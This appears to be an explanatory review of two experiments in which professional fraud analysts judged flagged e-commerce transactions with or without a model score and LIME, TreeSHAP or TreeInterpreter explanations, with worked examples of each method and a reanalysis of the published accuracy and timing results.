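# Experiments on whether model explanations help professional fraud analysts review flagged transactions

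## How flagged transactions are reviewed and how explanations can be tested

Many online retailers use a machine learning model to look for purchases made with stolen cards. The model gives each transaction a model score, which represents its risk of fraud, and software approves or declines most transactions based on that score alone. Human fraud analysts review the transactions with middling scores. Several methods can explain a model score by listing the features of the transaction that raised or lowered it, and fraud software can show analysts this list. Two experiments with professional analysts have tested whether the list helps.

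*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which three analysts judged real purchases using the transaction data alone, the data and the model score, or both with an explanation of the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, with a changed design, in which the same analysts judged transactions they had not seen before. In the first experiment, the analysts were most accurate with the data alone, and the score made them faster but less accurate. In the second, the score made them both faster and more accurate, but adding an explanation to the score slowed them down without improving their decisions.

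### From checkout to decision

Both experiments used the fraud model that a large e-commerce merchant had in live operation. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and the merchant's system scales its result to a score from 0 to 1000. Amarasinghe and colleagues report the cut-offs but not the merchant's name. The system automatically approves transactions that score below 500 (82.1% of transactions) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review transactions that score from 500 to 617 (the review band). They also review some transactions outside the band that the merchant's own rules flag, which make up 6.2% of the dataset. It is unclear whether the two automatic shares already exclude these rule-flagged transactions, so analysts could review anywhere from about 15% to 21% of transactions.

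Suppose the headphone purchase scores 560. The analyst opens a page showing the billing and shipping addresses, the items ordered, the browser and device type, the location of the buyer's IP address, and the history of the card or account. The page can also show the model score and, beneath the transaction details, an explanation called a feature attribution, which gives each listed feature a positive or negative number for how much it raised or lowered the score. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts described their work as building a mental picture of the purchase from the transaction details.

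The analyst can then approve, decline or escalate the order. Approving it brings in revenue if the buyer is genuine, but if the card is stolen, the merchant loses the goods, returns the money and pays a surcharge to the card processor. Declining it either stops a fraud or turns away a real customer, who may try another card or another shop. An analyst who cannot tell may escalate the transaction to a senior colleague, who researches it further or contacts the customer. Escalation is more likely to lead to the right decision but takes far more time. Speed matters throughout, and the analysts said that managers often change what they want from reviewers, such as around Black Friday.

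The model's scores help least with transactions in the review band, because the system has already removed the purchases that scored as clearly safe or clearly suspicious. The remaining scores lie within 117 points of each other on a scale of 1000, so a score of 560 tells an analyst little more than the fact that the case was sent for review. Jesus and colleagues note that people may also read a score near the middle of the scale as a sign that the model is unsure. The score may still carry some information inside the band, and an explanation could be useful just by pointing to the right part of a long page. But the explanation describes how the model reached a score that, within the band, separates fraud from legitimate purchases poorly. Amarasinghe and colleagues list a poor fit between feature attributions and this setting among the possible limitations of their own test.

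### Counting errors

Four measures recur in both experiments. The counts below are made up, for an analyst who reviews 200 transactions and escalates none.

| | Analyst declines | Analyst approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Legitimate | 17 | 153 | 170 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of reviewed transactions that are fraudulent, here 30 out of 200, or 15%. Recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that the analyst declines, 15 out of 30, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate transactions that the analyst declines, 17 out of 170, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, (15 + 153) out of 200, or 84%.

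That 84% looks respectable until one notices that an analyst who approved everything would reach 85% and catch no fraud at all. Accuracy depends on the base rate as well as on the analyst's skill:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

If half of the transactions were fraudulent, the same analyst would have an accuracy of 70% with the same recall and false positive rate. Accuracy figures from samples with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable.

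Jesus and colleagues chose accuracy, recall and the false positive rate because the denominators of all three are fixed once the researchers have drawn the sample, so they can work out in advance how many transactions they need. Precision is the share of declined transactions that are fraudulent (15 out of 32 in the table), so its denominator varies with how many transactions the analyst declines. None of these measures takes account of money. A missed fraud of $2,000 counts the same as a blocked order for $20, so the second experiment added a measure of lost revenue, percent dollar regret.

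### Reliance, and why a bare score makes it hard to measure

Researchers study reliance, or how far a person's decision follows the model's output, because a change in accuracy does not show how the analyst used the model. Overreliance is following the output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour separate from trust, because people may rely on a system they partly distrust if it saves them time.

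*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest formal definition of reliance. Reliance is the probability that the final decision (*a*) matches the model's recommendation (*m*), given that *m* differs from the decision the person would make alone (*h*). If an analyst would have declined the headphones anyway, and the model also recommends declining, the final "decline" is no evidence that the recommendation influenced the analyst. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that reliance cannot be inferred from cases in which the person and the model agree from the start.

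Most researchers ask people for a decision, show them the model's advice and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their decision when the advice is wrong.

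The fraud experiments lack both the initial decisions and the recommendations needed to measure reliance this way. Analysts gave one decision per transaction, with whatever information the condition allowed, so there is no record of what they would have decided without the score. The model gives only a score. A researcher could convert it into a recommendation by choosing a cut-off, but the measured reliance would then depend heavily on that choice. A cut-off of 500 would turn every transaction in the review band into a "decline", while 617 would turn every one into an "approve". Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure for continuous outputs, the weight of advice, which records how far people shift their own estimate towards the advice. It would require analysts to state a fraud risk before and after seeing the score, but their job is to give a verdict.

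Researchers can only compare groups of transactions. If analysts approve more purchases when they can see the score, the score changed their behaviour on average, but nobody can tell which decisions it changed. Shorter review times are also ambiguous. An analyst might stop looking because the score seems conclusive, or might reach the same independent judgement sooner.

### Three levels of evaluation

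Researchers usually test explanation methods without involving fraud analysts. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanation methods into three levels by how closely they resemble actual use.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses or how faithfully it reproduces the model's behaviour. This is cheap, and it suits immature methods or settings where experiments on people would be unethical. However, it is hard to know whether the property matters to anyone.

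In human-grounded evaluation, people do simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, or do forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output from the input and an explanation. Lay people can take part, so samples can be large and costs can be low.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the real users, task and data they are meant for. For example, Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should judge a system that gives homework hints by whether students do better on a later test. They also include experiments in which experts do a simpler or partial version of their job. They recommend human-written explanations as an important baseline, but neither fraud experiment included them.

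For fraud review, a functionally grounded test might check whether changing a feature that the explanation marks as important changes the model's score. A human-grounded test might have crowdworkers guess the score from the explanation. An application-grounded test measures whether analysts stop more fraud, block fewer customers or finish sooner. Success in the first two tests, which are cheaper to run, is weak evidence of success in the third. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's performance at guessing the model's output, known as forward simulation, did not predict whether explanations helped them with an actual decision.

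A weakness of testing explanations with professional analysts is the small number of participants. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, the average study had about 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers. The fraud experiments had three participants, who according to Amarasinghe and colleagues were all the analysts available for the setting.

### Why the test needs three conditions

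An analyst who sees an explanation also sees the score it explains. If researchers compare analysts who have both with analysts who have only the transaction data, any difference combines the effects of the score and the explanation. Suppose accuracy is 70% with the data alone and 76% with the score and an explanation. Researchers couldn't tell from these results whether the score raised accuracy to 76% and the explanation did nothing, or the score raised it to 80% and the explanation distracted analysts and lowered it by four points.

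XAI Test, a procedure developed by Jesus and colleagues, separates the effect of a model's score from the effect of its explanation by comparing three conditions: data only, data plus score, and data plus score plus explanation. The difference in results between the first two conditions measures what the score contributes, and the difference between the last two measures what the explanation adds. The second difference is the one that matters to a merchant who already has a model and is deciding whether to display explanations as well. These comparisons are valid only if the transactions are comparable across conditions and the analysts have not changed in the meantime. Both experiments ran the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could affect the comparison.

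A well-known medical study lacked the middle condition, a prediction without an explanation, so it could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, a preprint whose journal version followed in 2018, built a system called Prescience that predicts when a patient's blood oxygen will fall dangerously low. They replayed recorded surgery data to five practising anaesthesiologists, who estimated the patient's risk relative to normal in 198 cases at the start of an operation and at 523 moments during one. For about half of the cases, each doctor saw Prescience's predicted risk and the factors behind it, and for the other half, only the patient data.

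The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with low oxygen receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with risk and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
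| During operation | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors improved a great deal, which is good evidence that the system as a whole can help experts. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because no doctor saw the predicted risk without them. The last column shows that a doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the predicted risk would have beaten the assisted average on both tasks. Lundberg and colleagues themselves observed that when doctors moved their estimate away from the system's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The predicted risk alone could have produced the whole gain, or the explanations might have helped by persuading doctors to take it seriously. Only a condition in which doctors saw the predicted risk without an explanation could have distinguished these possibilities.

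### Who ran the fraud experiments

Feedzai, a Portuguese company that supplies fraud detection software, was involved in both experiments. Six of the first paper's seven authors list Feedzai as an affiliation. One of the six also lists the University of Porto, where the seventh works. European regional development money and the Portuguese science foundation partly funded the project. The second experiment's paper has four authors from Feedzai and five from Carnegie Mellon University, one of whom had moved to Stanford by the time the AAAI conference published it in 2024. The AAAI version, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues' *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, acknowledges partial funding from Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society.

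Several authors work for the firm that supplies the system being tested, and the two papers share four authors, so the second experiment is not an independent replication. The firm would presumably prefer a finding that scores and explanations help, but the first paper reported that the score made analysts less accurate, and the second that explanations wasted their time. It is therefore hard to argue that commercial interest drove the main results.

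## How LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter explain a fraud score

Both experiments tested the explanation methods LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. All three produce feature attributions, but they calculate them differently and often rank different features as most important for a given transaction.

A toy fraud model illustrates how the three methods work. It is a single decision tree, which sorts transactions through yes-or-no splits until each one reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds the model's output. The first split is on whether the card is new to the shop. Transactions with new cards are split again on whether the billing and shipping addresses differ. The output is 1 if the card is new and the addresses differ, and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds for half of all transactions, independently of the other, so a quarter of transactions get a 1 and the average output is 0.25.

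Suppose the headphone order comes from a new card and has different addresses. The tree outputs 1, and the three methods each give different values for how much the card and the addresses contributed.

### TreeInterpreter

Ando Saabas introduced TreeInterpreter in a blog post, *Interpreting random forests*, and a Python library followed in 2015. The post begins with an analyst at a credit card company who wants to know why a random forest classified a transaction as fraudulent. Palczewska and colleagues had already published a method of the same kind in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013), but Saabas arrived at his independently.

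Every node in a trained tree has an average, which is the mean outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) of the training transactions that reached it. TreeInterpreter uses these averages as follows:

1. Start with the average at the root, the top of the tree.
2. Follow the transaction down the tree. At each split, take the average in the node below minus the average in the node above, and attribute the difference to the feature that the split tests.
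3. If several splits on the path test the same feature, add up its differences.
4. For a random forest, do this for every tree and average the results.

The contributions then account for the whole score:

score = average at the root + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature M

The average at the root of the toy model is 0.25. Half of the new-card transactions also have different addresses, so the average rises to 0.50 after the first split and the card contributes 0.25. The second split takes the order to a leaf with an average of 1, so the addresses contribute 0.50.

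The addresses get twice as much as the card only because the tree tests them second. A tree that split on the addresses first would give the same output for every transaction, but TreeInterpreter would swap the two figures. If fraud also required a third condition, such as an order placed at night, the contributions would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.50 from the top of the tree to the bottom. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show in *Explainable AI for Trees* that this bias against splits near the root holds generally for AND trees like this one. They find it especially worrying because the usual training procedure picks the most informative split first, so the features near the root are probably the most important.

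### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP averages each feature's contribution over every possible order of the features, so the result does not depend on the order in which the tree splits on them. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for this transaction and its average output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents the algorithm.

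The calculation needs f(S), the model's expected output for a transaction when only the features in the set S are known. To estimate f(S), the algorithm goes down the tree and follows the transaction's own branch wherever a split tests a known feature. Where a split tests an unknown feature, it averages the results from both branches, weighted by how many training transactions went down each. f(S) is the model's overall average output when no features are known, and its output for that transaction when all of them are.

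Now reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. The SHAP value of feature i is its average change over all orders:

SHAP value of i = (1 / M!) × Σ [ f(P and i) − f(P) ]

M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, and P is the set of features that come before feature i in each order.

The toy model's two features can be added in either order. Adding the card first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.50, and adding the addresses then raises it to 1. If the addresses come first, they add 0.25 and the card adds 0.50. Each feature's average contribution is therefore 0.375. TreeInterpreter reports only the contributions from the card-first order.

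Direct calculation is infeasible for a real fraud model. The model in the first experiment had 111 features, which form about 2.6 × 10³³ possible sets. TreeSHAP gets the exact answer in one pass down each tree by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would lead to each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. Lundberg and colleagues report that it took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10.

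The theoretical case for SHAP values is that no other attribution based on f(S) has all three of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the average output add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that never changes the expected output gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, or the same effect, whatever else is known, the feature's attribution does not fall.

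TreeInterpreter has the first two properties but not consistency. The 2018 paper illustrates the problem with two small trees that predict a patient's risk of disease. The first tree outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else, and splits on fever first. The second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. Cough matters more in the second tree, and its SHAP value for a patient with both symptoms rises from 30 to 35. But its TreeInterpreter value falls from 40 to 25, because cough is now the first split. A TreeInterpreter list can therefore mislead an analyst about which of two features the model depends on more.

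Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the rise in risk between the symptoms. Most often, people divided it equally, as TreeSHAP does. Fewer gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as TreeInterpreter does. This is some evidence that SHAP values match intuition in a simple symmetrical case, but the tree is much simpler than a forest with 111 features.

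The gap between TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter can shrink as a forest grows. Different trees test features in different orders, so averaging over many trees also partly averages over orders, as TreeSHAP does. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) prove that the two methods give identical results for an infinite forest of fully grown random trees with yes-or-no features. Real forests are finite and their splits are not random, so some difference remains.

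### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, does not look inside the model at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any model by scoring many altered versions of an input and fitting a simple model to the scores. In general form, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's score for an altered version z, w(z) is a weight that is larger for versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of the simple model g. The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

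Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the software does by default with a table of numerical features:

1. Divide the range of each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the background data.
2. Create 5,000 altered copies of the transaction. For each feature of each copy, pick a bin at random and then draw a value from a bell curve fitted to the data in that bin.
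3. Score every copy with the real model.
4. Mark each feature of each copy with a 1 if it falls in the same bin as the original transaction and a 0 if it does not.
5. Give each copy a weight of exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of features marked 0 and ν is a width setting.
6. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the scores from the 1s and 0s, and report its largest coefficients.

In the toy model there are only four possible transactions, and the simplest version of LIME fits an unweighted linear model to all four. The best fit is

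output ≈ −0.25 + 0.5 × (card is new) + 0.5 × (addresses differ)

The card and the addresses get 0.5 each, but the fitted output for the headphone order is 0.75 instead of the tree's 1. The fit is off by 0.25 for the other three transactions too. No linear model could do better on all four, because the effect of a new card depends on whether the addresses differ, and a linear model gives the card one fixed effect. With the default weights, each coefficient becomes about 0.58 and the fitted output for this order becomes about 0.83, slightly closer to the tree's output.

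| | Starting value | Card is new | Addresses differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| LIME, unweighted | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

LIME's figures are larger because LIME makes a different comparison. TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP both divide up the difference between this order's score and the average score. A LIME coefficient compares the scores of copies that match the order on one feature with those of copies that don't. Copies with a new card score 0.5 on average and copies with an old card score 0, so the card's coefficient is 0.5. With a third condition, each unweighted coefficient would drop to 0.25, and the fitted output for an order that met all three would be 0.5, half the true output. The TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter contributions, added to the average score, would still equal 1.

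Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough copies, LIME's coefficients settle at fixed values. If the real model is linear, these values are proportional to its own coefficients, and features that the model does not use get zero, apart from sampling noise. But Garreau and von Luxburg also find that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes, as decision trees do, and the fraud model is a forest of such trees.

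By default, LIME also draws each feature separately, which ignores correlations between them. It might combine a card from one country with a bank from another, so the explanation depends partly on how the model scores nearly impossible purchases. The default explanation also depends only on which bins the transaction's values fall in. If a bin ended at $50, changing an order from $20 to $49 would not change the explanation, but changing it from $49 to $51 could alter it considerably.

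### Why LIME may be less local than its name suggests

The weights in step 5 are supposed to make the explanation local by giving more influence to copies that resemble the transaction. Their effect depends on the width ν, which is √(0.75 × number of features) by default, according to Garreau and von Luxburg. At that width, a copy that shares no bins with the original still gets a weight of about 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that shares all of them.

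With 111 features, the weighting does almost nothing. If each feature has four bins, 25% of the copies share the original's bin for any one feature before weighting, and about 25.1% do so afterwards. The explanation is then close to a summary of how the model behaves across all transactions. When the width is very large, the coefficient for a feature comes down to a simple formula, where p is the number of bins:

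coefficient = p / (p − 1) × (average score of copies in the transaction's bin − average score of all copies)

This formula doesn't use the transaction's other features, so each feature can have only four coefficients, one for each bin, however many transactions LIME explains. A feature with a strong overall effect will therefore reach the top of the list repeatedly.

Jesus and colleagues probably used a width close to this default. They ran TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter with standard settings. For LIME, they used 100,000 random transactions from the model's training data as background, fixed the random seed so repeated runs would give the same answer, and created 5,000 copies per explanation. They report that changing the number of copies was the only adjustment that improved LIME's own measure of fit, and they mention no change to the width.

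### What the analysts saw

For each transaction, the researchers ranked the 111 features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign, and showed analysts only the top six. They replaced the technical feature names with plain descriptions and converted values into familiar units, such as seconds into days. Features that pushed the score towards fraud appeared in red, and those that pushed it away appeared in green. For the headphone order, a made-up example might have "Card first used at this shop: today" in red and "Age of customer account: 900 days" in green. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the six-feature limit and the two colours in the second experiment.

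Jesus and colleagues showed all three methods' explanations in the same format so that any difference in the results would come from the content of the explanations and not their appearance. As a result, the analysts could not see much of the mathematical difference between the methods. In the toy model, every method would produce the same two red lines, and only TreeInterpreter would clearly put the addresses above the card. Local accuracy, one of the main advantages of TreeSHAP over LIME, is a property of all 111 attributions together, so an analyst who saw six of them could not add them up to get the score. The explanations could differ on the screen only in which six features appeared, in what order and in which colour.

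The colours are also easy to misread. Red means that a feature raised the model's score from a starting point, which for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter is the average output on the training data. Most of the merchant's transactions score below the review band, so if the training data were similar, nearly every transaction in the band would score above that average. The attributions for those transactions would then add up to a positive number, whether or not the purchase was fraudulent. They would show why a transaction scored 560 instead of an ordinary low score, which would do little to help analysts tell fraudulent purchases from legitimate ones within the band.

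### How far the explanations agreed

Jesus and colleagues used all three methods to explain the transactions in the first experiment and counted how many of the six features each pair of methods had in common. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their features, LIME and TreeSHAP shared 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. Two lists of six features picked at random from 111 would share about 5%, so the methods agreed far more than they would by chance. But an analyst who switched methods would still have seen about half of the list change, and sometimes most of it.

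The methods also differed in how much their explanations varied from one transaction to the next.

| | LIME | TreeSHAP | TreeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that appeared at least once, out of 111 | 34 (30.6%) | 89 (80.2%) | 107 (96.4%) |
| Share of explanations containing the method's commonest feature | 89.7% | not reported | 45.3% |

LIME's most common feature appeared in about nine out of ten explanations. A feature that appears in almost every explanation does little to distinguish one transaction from another, and Jesus and colleagues suggest that this repetition may be why the analysts liked LIME least. LIME's wide default weighting would explain the repetition, since it favours features with a strong average effect.

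The same mechanism might explain why LIME and TreeInterpreter have the least in common. Features with a strong average effect tend to sit near the top of trees, where TreeInterpreter gives them too little weight. It gives more weight to features lower down, which vary from path to path. TreeSHAP corrects this bias, but its output still depends on the individual transaction, which would put it between the other two. Jesus and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other differences between the methods could also have contributed.

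Methods with low overlap may still have given analysts similar advice. A fraud model often has several features that measure nearly the same thing, such as the number of purchases on a card in the past hour and in the past day. If two explanations each picked a different one of these, they would count as disagreeing even though an analyst would look at the same part of the page. The published figures also cover only which features appeared, so they do not show how often two methods gave the same feature opposite colours.

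Users may not notice that explanations disagree, even when they see them side by side. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) built dashboards for the fraud team at Achmea, a Dutch insurer, to explain a model's predictions of sick-leave insurance fraud. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each. One technique in the dashboards used the same path calculation as TreeInterpreter, another showed how the prediction changed as a single feature varied, and a third extracted simple rules from the trees. The features identified as most important differed between the three techniques.

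Five fraud experts reviewed the dashboards and were very positive about them. They did not question the explanations, even when the researchers prompted them to, and they tended to treat the listed features as causes of fraud instead of patterns the model had found. Collaris and colleagues warn that such ready trust is a particular danger when researchers test explanations with users.

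## The first experiment with fraud analysts, 2021

Jesus and colleagues judged explanations mainly by whether analysts made the right decisions with them, and considered the analysts' opinions separately. They gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 past purchases whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and recorded every decision and how long it took. They presented the results in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

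### The XAI Test procedure

The experiment followed XAI Test, the authors' three-condition procedure, which has five steps:

1. Write down the hypotheses.
2. Settle the set-up, including the users, data, model, explanation methods and measures.
3. Choose the statistical tests, and decide how large a difference they should be able to detect.
4. Run the three stages, adding information at each one.
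5. Apply the tests to the results.

XAI Test also requires a questionnaire about the explanations and an agreement set, a group of transactions that every analyst reviews. Researchers use the agreement set to check whether extra information makes analysts' decisions more similar.

Jesus and colleagues hypothesized that analysts would perform better with the score than with the data alone, and better with explanations than in one or both of the other conditions. They also expected the three explanation methods to affect performance differently, and the analysts to see differences in how relevant, useful and varied the explanations were. Finally, they expected both scores and explanations to make the analysts agree more often.

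### How the researchers ran the experiment

All 1,300 transactions came from the review band in November 2019. The researchers chose them so that half were fraudulent, compared with the 15% that Amarasinghe and colleagues report for ordinary review. The three analysts were experienced users of the review system. They could approve or decline each purchase but not escalate it.

The analysts first reviewed 200 transactions with the data only, then 200 with the data and the model score. In the third stage they reviewed 300 transactions for each explanation method, 100 per analyst, so each analyst contributed equally to the results for every method. Jesus and colleagues added information in this order to let the analysts adapt their understanding of the task gradually.

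The samples in the first two stages had 200 transactions each because the analysts had limited time. The researchers used the results from those stages to calculate that 300 transactions per method would be enough in the third to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 percentage points.

Jesus and colleagues called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.10. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions had the same effect. Many studies use a stricter threshold of 0.05. The researchers chose 0.10 because they considered a false alarm as bad as a missed effect and accepted a 10% risk of each. When they compared several pairs of conditions, they applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of comparisons.

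### Accuracy and review time

| Condition | Transactions | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.00 | 35.87 | 15.74 | 59.50 |
| Score | 200 | 51.02 | 25.00 | 19.57 | 44.61 |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.59 | 27.03 | 10.07 | 50.29 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.52 | 25.55 | 12.67 | 43.03 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.73 | 31.08 | 12.00 | 45.72 |

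The score cut the average review time by a quarter (p < 0.01) but lowered accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.08). Analysts were also significantly faster with explanations from any of the methods than with the data alone. Review times with TreeInterpreter differed significantly from those with LIME (p < 0.01) and TreeSHAP (p = 0.091).

No other difference in the table was significant. Jesus and colleagues found no significant effect on recall or the false positive rate in any comparison, and no significant difference on any measure between an explanation condition and the score alone.

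Accuracy was low throughout. Half the transactions in the sample were fraudulent, so approving everything or guessing at random would give about 50% accuracy. Analysts who saw the score did hardly better than that. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score lowered accuracy because these transactions all lie near the model's decision threshold, where its output is most uncertain.

### The fall in accuracy after the score appeared

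The published percentages are precise enough to work out the number of decisions behind them. For example, a recall of 35.87% fits 33 out of 92 frauds, and a false positive rate of 15.74% fits 17 out of 108 legitimate purchases, which leaves 91 judged correctly. Together these make 124 correct decisions out of 200, which matches the published accuracy of 62.00%. The counts below are inferred in the same way and reproduce every published figure except the recall for TreeInterpreter, which comes out at 25.50% instead of the published 25.55%.

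| Condition | Frauds declined | Legitimate purchases declined | Accuracy at an even mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 33 of 92 | 17 of 108 | 60.1 |
| Score | 26 of 104 | 18 of 92 | 52.7 |
| Score and LIME | 40 of 148 | 15 of 149 | 58.5 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 38 of 149 | 19 of 150 | 56.4 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 46 of 148 | 18 of 150 | 59.5 |

The first two arms apparently had different shares of fraud. In the data-only arm, 46% of decisions involved fraudulent purchases, compared with 53% in the score arm. The analysts approved at least three-quarters of purchases in every arm, so they would make more errors in an arm with more fraud even if they worked equally well in the two arms.

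The last column removes this imbalance by averaging recall and the share of legitimate purchases that the analysts approved. On this measure, accuracy fell by about 7 points instead of 11, and the statistical evidence for a fall is weaker. An ordinary test on the original counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the published 0.08 presumably includes the correction for multiple comparisons. With fraud and legitimate purchases weighted equally, the p-value is about 0.08 before any correction, and the correction would probably raise it above 0.10.

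With the data alone, the analysts declined 36% of frauds and 16% of legitimate purchases. With the score, they declined 25% and 20%, so they declined frauds only slightly more often than legitimate purchases. This is reasonable evidence that they performed worse with the score, but the true drop is probably smaller than 11 points.

The tests also treat every decision as independent, although the same three analysts made them all. If one analyst was tired or distracted during the score stage, that would have affected about a third of the decisions in that arm. Jesus and colleagues pool the analysts' results, so readers cannot tell whether all three became less accurate or only one did.

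### Whether explanations improved on the score alone

Analysts were more accurate with every explanation method than with the score alone, by 7.6 percentage points for LIME, 5.5 for TreeInterpreter and 8.7 for TreeSHAP. With equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, the gains would be 5.8, 3.7 and 6.8 points. Most of the improvement came from blocking fewer legitimate customers. LIME, for instance, raised recall by only 2 points but lowered the false positive rate by 9.5 points. TreeSHAP raised recall the most, by 6 points.

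None of these gains was significant, but the experiment was too small to rule them out. Jesus and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 15 points, about twice the size of the gains they observed. If explanations truly raised accuracy by 8 points, from 51% to 59%, a test at the 0.10 level with these sample sizes would detect the improvement only a little more than half of the time. It would detect a true gain of 5 points less than a third of the time, and correcting for multiple comparisons would lower both figures.

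The results are therefore consistent with explanations having no effect or restoring most of the accuracy that analysts lost when they were shown the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that explanations had produced a statistically significant increase in accuracy in the first experiment. This is incorrect, since Jesus and colleagues state that the improvement over the score alone was not significant.

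A later, larger study found no sign of such a gain. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. They randomised which explanation, if any, a participant saw, and tested eight versions of Shapley values, the approach behind TreeSHAP. The odds ratios, which divide the odds of a right decision with an explanation by the odds without one, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. None differed significantly from 1, the value that means no effect.

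On the same scale, the gains in the first experiment correspond to odds ratios of about 1.25 for TreeInterpreter, 1.36 for LIME and 1.42 for TreeSHAP, all larger than the best result in the 2026 study. But that study's estimates are uncertain enough that some of the eight versions could have effects that large. The study is also only indirect evidence about the three analysts in 2021, because most of its participants were not fraud analysts and only one of its five datasets concerned fraud.

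### A puzzle in the review times

The p-values for review time are hard to reconcile with the averages. Compared with the data-only condition, TreeInterpreter saved 16.5 seconds per transaction on average and LIME saved 9.2. The larger saving would normally have the smaller p-value, especially as the two samples were the same size, but Jesus and colleagues report 0.09 for TreeInterpreter and 0.0001 for LIME.

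The researchers may have swapped the two p-values by accident, or the test and the averages may have measured different things. The researchers compared times with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the times from two conditions together and checks whether those from one condition tend to rank higher. According to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, this test does not in general compare means, and it can give a small p-value even when the means and medians of two groups are equal.

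For example, most LIME reviews might have been quick, with a few very long ones raising the average, while TreeInterpreter might have had slower typical reviews but few very long ones. The significant difference between LIME and TreeInterpreter could then mean that a typical LIME review was faster, which would contradict Jesus and colleagues' conclusion that TreeInterpreter leads to significantly faster decisions. Median times would help settle the matter, but they give only averages and their confidence intervals.

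The paper also contains a smaller inconsistency. Jesus and colleagues write that all three methods increased review time compared with the score alone, although not significantly. Their results show that the analysts were 1.6 seconds faster with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

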